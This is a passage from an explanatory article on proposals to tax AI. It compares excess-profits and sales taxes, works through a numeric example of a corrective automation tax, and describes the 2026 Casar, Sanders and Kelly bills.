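An excess-profits tax falls only on what a company earns above a normal return. If an AI company has invested $10 billion, and its investors need $1 billion a year to make that worthwhile, then earnings of $4 billion include $3 billion of excess profit, and a 50% tax on the excess takes $1.5 billion. Like other profit taxes, it gives the company no reason to raise its prices, so shareholders bear the cost and the tax does not affect another firm's decision about whether to replace its bookkeeper with AI.

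The state would have to separate a company's AI profits from its other profits. Faivre and Cen mention a proposal to make companies put their AI business into its own subsidiary. But if the parent company charged that subsidiary $3 billion more for computing, the excess profit would disappear from the subsidiary's accounts. Taxing the whole group's excess profits would prevent this, but would also tax profits unrelated to AI.

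### Final sales

A tax on what households buy is the simplest to run, because most countries already have one. Korinek and Lockwood would apply it to AI services only when a household buys them, which leaves the bookkeeping service untaxed. The main way to avoid it would be to buy a personal AI assistant through an employer's account.

Others doubt that AI needs a tax of its own. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told Bloomberg Government that he does not expect AI to displace people too quickly for the country to cope. He thinks taxes on income and consumption will still work when people earn their income in a new way. Muresianu makes a similar case for the Tax Foundation in *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, recommending a move towards consumption taxes and reforms to unemployment insurance and the tax treatment of training. He thinks these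 changes are justified whether or not AI transforms the economy.

The case for a sales tax is strong if the only problem is lost revenue. But a sales tax does not change a firm's decision to automate, so it does not address Beraja and Zorzi's concern about workers who cannot borrow, or the waste when a firm automates to avoid paying a job premium.

### Why one rate cannot both correct and fund

One tax will rarely both correct a harm and pay for a service, but Scott Santens, a basic income campaigner, wants a corrective automation tax to fund universal health care.

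The seven firms in the layoff trap show how these aims conflict. They have 700 jobs between them, and health care for the workers might cost $10,000 each per year, or $7 million in total.

| Charge per automated job | Jobs automated at each firm | Revenue from all seven firms |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 55 | $1.9 million |
| $15,000 (the corrective rate) | 35 | $3.7 million |
| $25,000 | 15 | $2.6 million |
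| $32,500 | 0 | $0 |

The corrective rate pays for about half of the health care. A higher rate collects less, because firms then automate fewer jobs. No rate in this example raises more than about $3.7 million.

The tax would cover the full cost of the health service if AI became much easier to install. If integrating AI never cost more than $15,000 a job, all seven firms would automate all their jobs even with a $15,000 tax on each one, and the state would collect $10.5 million. But the tax would then save no jobs, so it would fully fund the health service only when it no longer served its original purpose.

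The conflict is much smaller when the spending shrinks with the harm. If the state uses each $15,000 to retrain the person whose job the machine took, it always has $15,000 per displaced worker, whether there are 245 of them or 700. Tobacco taxes can work similarly. California raised its tobacco tax in 2016 and, as Faivre and Cen note, spent part of the money on teaching schoolchildren not to smoke. If fewer people smoke, the tax raises less, but the state also needs less of that teaching. But the need for health care does not fall when firms stop automating.

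Warren's plans raise the same difficulty. In an essay quoted by Common Dreams, she says AI taxes should help pay for universal health care, free education and apprenticeships, a jobs guarantee and better unemployment insurance. Unemployment insurance costs less when fewer people lose their jobs, so a corrective tax could reasonably support it. Universal health care and free education would need a broader and steadier source of revenue.

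### Casar's token tax

The bill that Casar introduced on 6 August 2026 is the most developed attempt to connect an AI tax to unemployment. PRIA's summary, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, describes a tax of 2% on the market value of the tokens a company processes or 3% on its sales of AI services, whichever is larger. The rates rise when unemployment goes above 5% on the official U-4 measure, which also counts people who have given up looking for work because they think there is none for them.

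In practice, most companies would pay the sales tax. If a company processes $100 million worth of tokens and sells them all at that price, the token tax is $2 million and the sales tax is $3 million. The token tax is larger only if the company processes tokens worth more than 1.5 times its sales, for example because it runs a popular free chatbot.

Casar's office says the tax would save jobs by helping to offset the tax break companies get for automating. The 3% tax on the $15,000 bookkeeping service is $450, about an eighth of the $3,825 the firm saves in payroll tax. At its starting rates, the tax would save few jobs and mainly raise money.

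All of that money would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. It would give grants to states, towns, tribes, schools and charities to hire people in 17 fields, including child care, housing, health and local news. Each job would have to be full-time and include health insurance and at least twelve weeks of paid family and medical leave.

If such a job costs $60,000 a year, the starting rate of 3% would pay for 50,000 of them for every $100 billion of AI sales. Creating the 1.5 million white-collar jobs that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US think are missing would cost $90 billion a year. Raising that much would take $3 trillion of AI sales at 3%, or a rate of 18% if sales were $500 billion.

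The computer scientist Serena Booth defends the plan as insurance. In a statement published by Casar's office, she says the tax will raise little if the technology industry is wrong about mass job losses, and will give the country money to respond if it is right. The trigger suits this purpose fairly well. It is also roughly what a corrective tax would need, because firms are hurt more when the displaced workers who used to buy from them cannot find other jobs.

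But unemployment also rises in recessions that have nothing to do with AI. The bill would then raise taxes on AI companies when their customers were already cutting back. It could also miss harm, because a graduate programmer who ends up working in a café does not count as unemployed.

The House sent the bill to its committees on education and the workforce and on taxation, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026). PRIA lists one more supporter since then, Representative Ro Khanna, and no votes on the bill.

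### Sanders's fund

A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 18 June 2026 would take half of each large AI company's shares for a public fund. It relies on the benefit principle. Its opening findings describe AI as a public resource that gets its value from "humanity's collective intelligence", including people's books, computer code and conversations.

The U.S. Congress' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* covers any company with over $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, AI chips, large AI models or advanced robots. That includes many more companies than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which news reports often name as the ones that would pay. Companies that also do other business would have to split off the AI part.

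According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Sanders expects the fund to pay each person about $1,000 a year at first, or $340 billion a year for 340 million people. The bill allows the government to spend 5% of the fund's value each year, so the fund would have to be worth $6.8 trillion and the companies $13.6 trillion. The fund may not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from the companies' dividends. Large American companies typically pay out less than 2% of their market value a year, and Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies make no profit.

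After the first payment, a company would also have to give the fund an equal number of shares each time it issued new ones. This would discourage investment far more than a 5% tax would. If a company sold $100 of new shares to build a data centre, the data centre would have to add $200 to the company's value for the private owners to break even. Borrowing the $100 would avoid this problem, because the fund would share the cost of repaying the loan. AI companies would therefore have a strong reason to rely on debt, which would make them more likely to fail if AI disappoints.

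The bill is also meant to keep the government from putting its dividends first. A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and appoint representatives to company boards. They would have to promote goals such as worker welfare and public safety, even when this cost shareholders money. Sanders says they could block decisions that lead to widespread job losses, though the fund might then have less to pay out.

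The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* was still in committee in August (BillTrack50, 2026). Roll Call thought it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, although President Trump has also talked about the public becoming a partner in AI companies.

### Kelly's trust fund

Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, has moved from a list of possible taxes to a bill. His office's *Kelly Releases AI for America* describes his earlier plan, in which he suggested that AI companies could pay for their heavy use of power, water and land, or be taxed on profits from AI advertising tools or on sudden gains in revenue.

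Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in late September 2026, would create a trust fund for workers, job seekers and their communities. *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that new taxes on AI and digital advertising would fund worker programmes and higher unemployment benefits. Only the largest technology companies would pay. The advertising tax would not depend on whether a firm automates jobs, so this part of the plan is purely a way to raise money from rich companies.

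None of the three bills has become law, and all will expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first, though their sponsors could reintroduce them in the next one. Faivre and Cen point out that a tax has an advantage over most other laws about AI because Congress can pass tax measures through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Lawmakers who want to slow automation may therefore choose a tax because it can pass, even where another kind of law would suit the purpose better.
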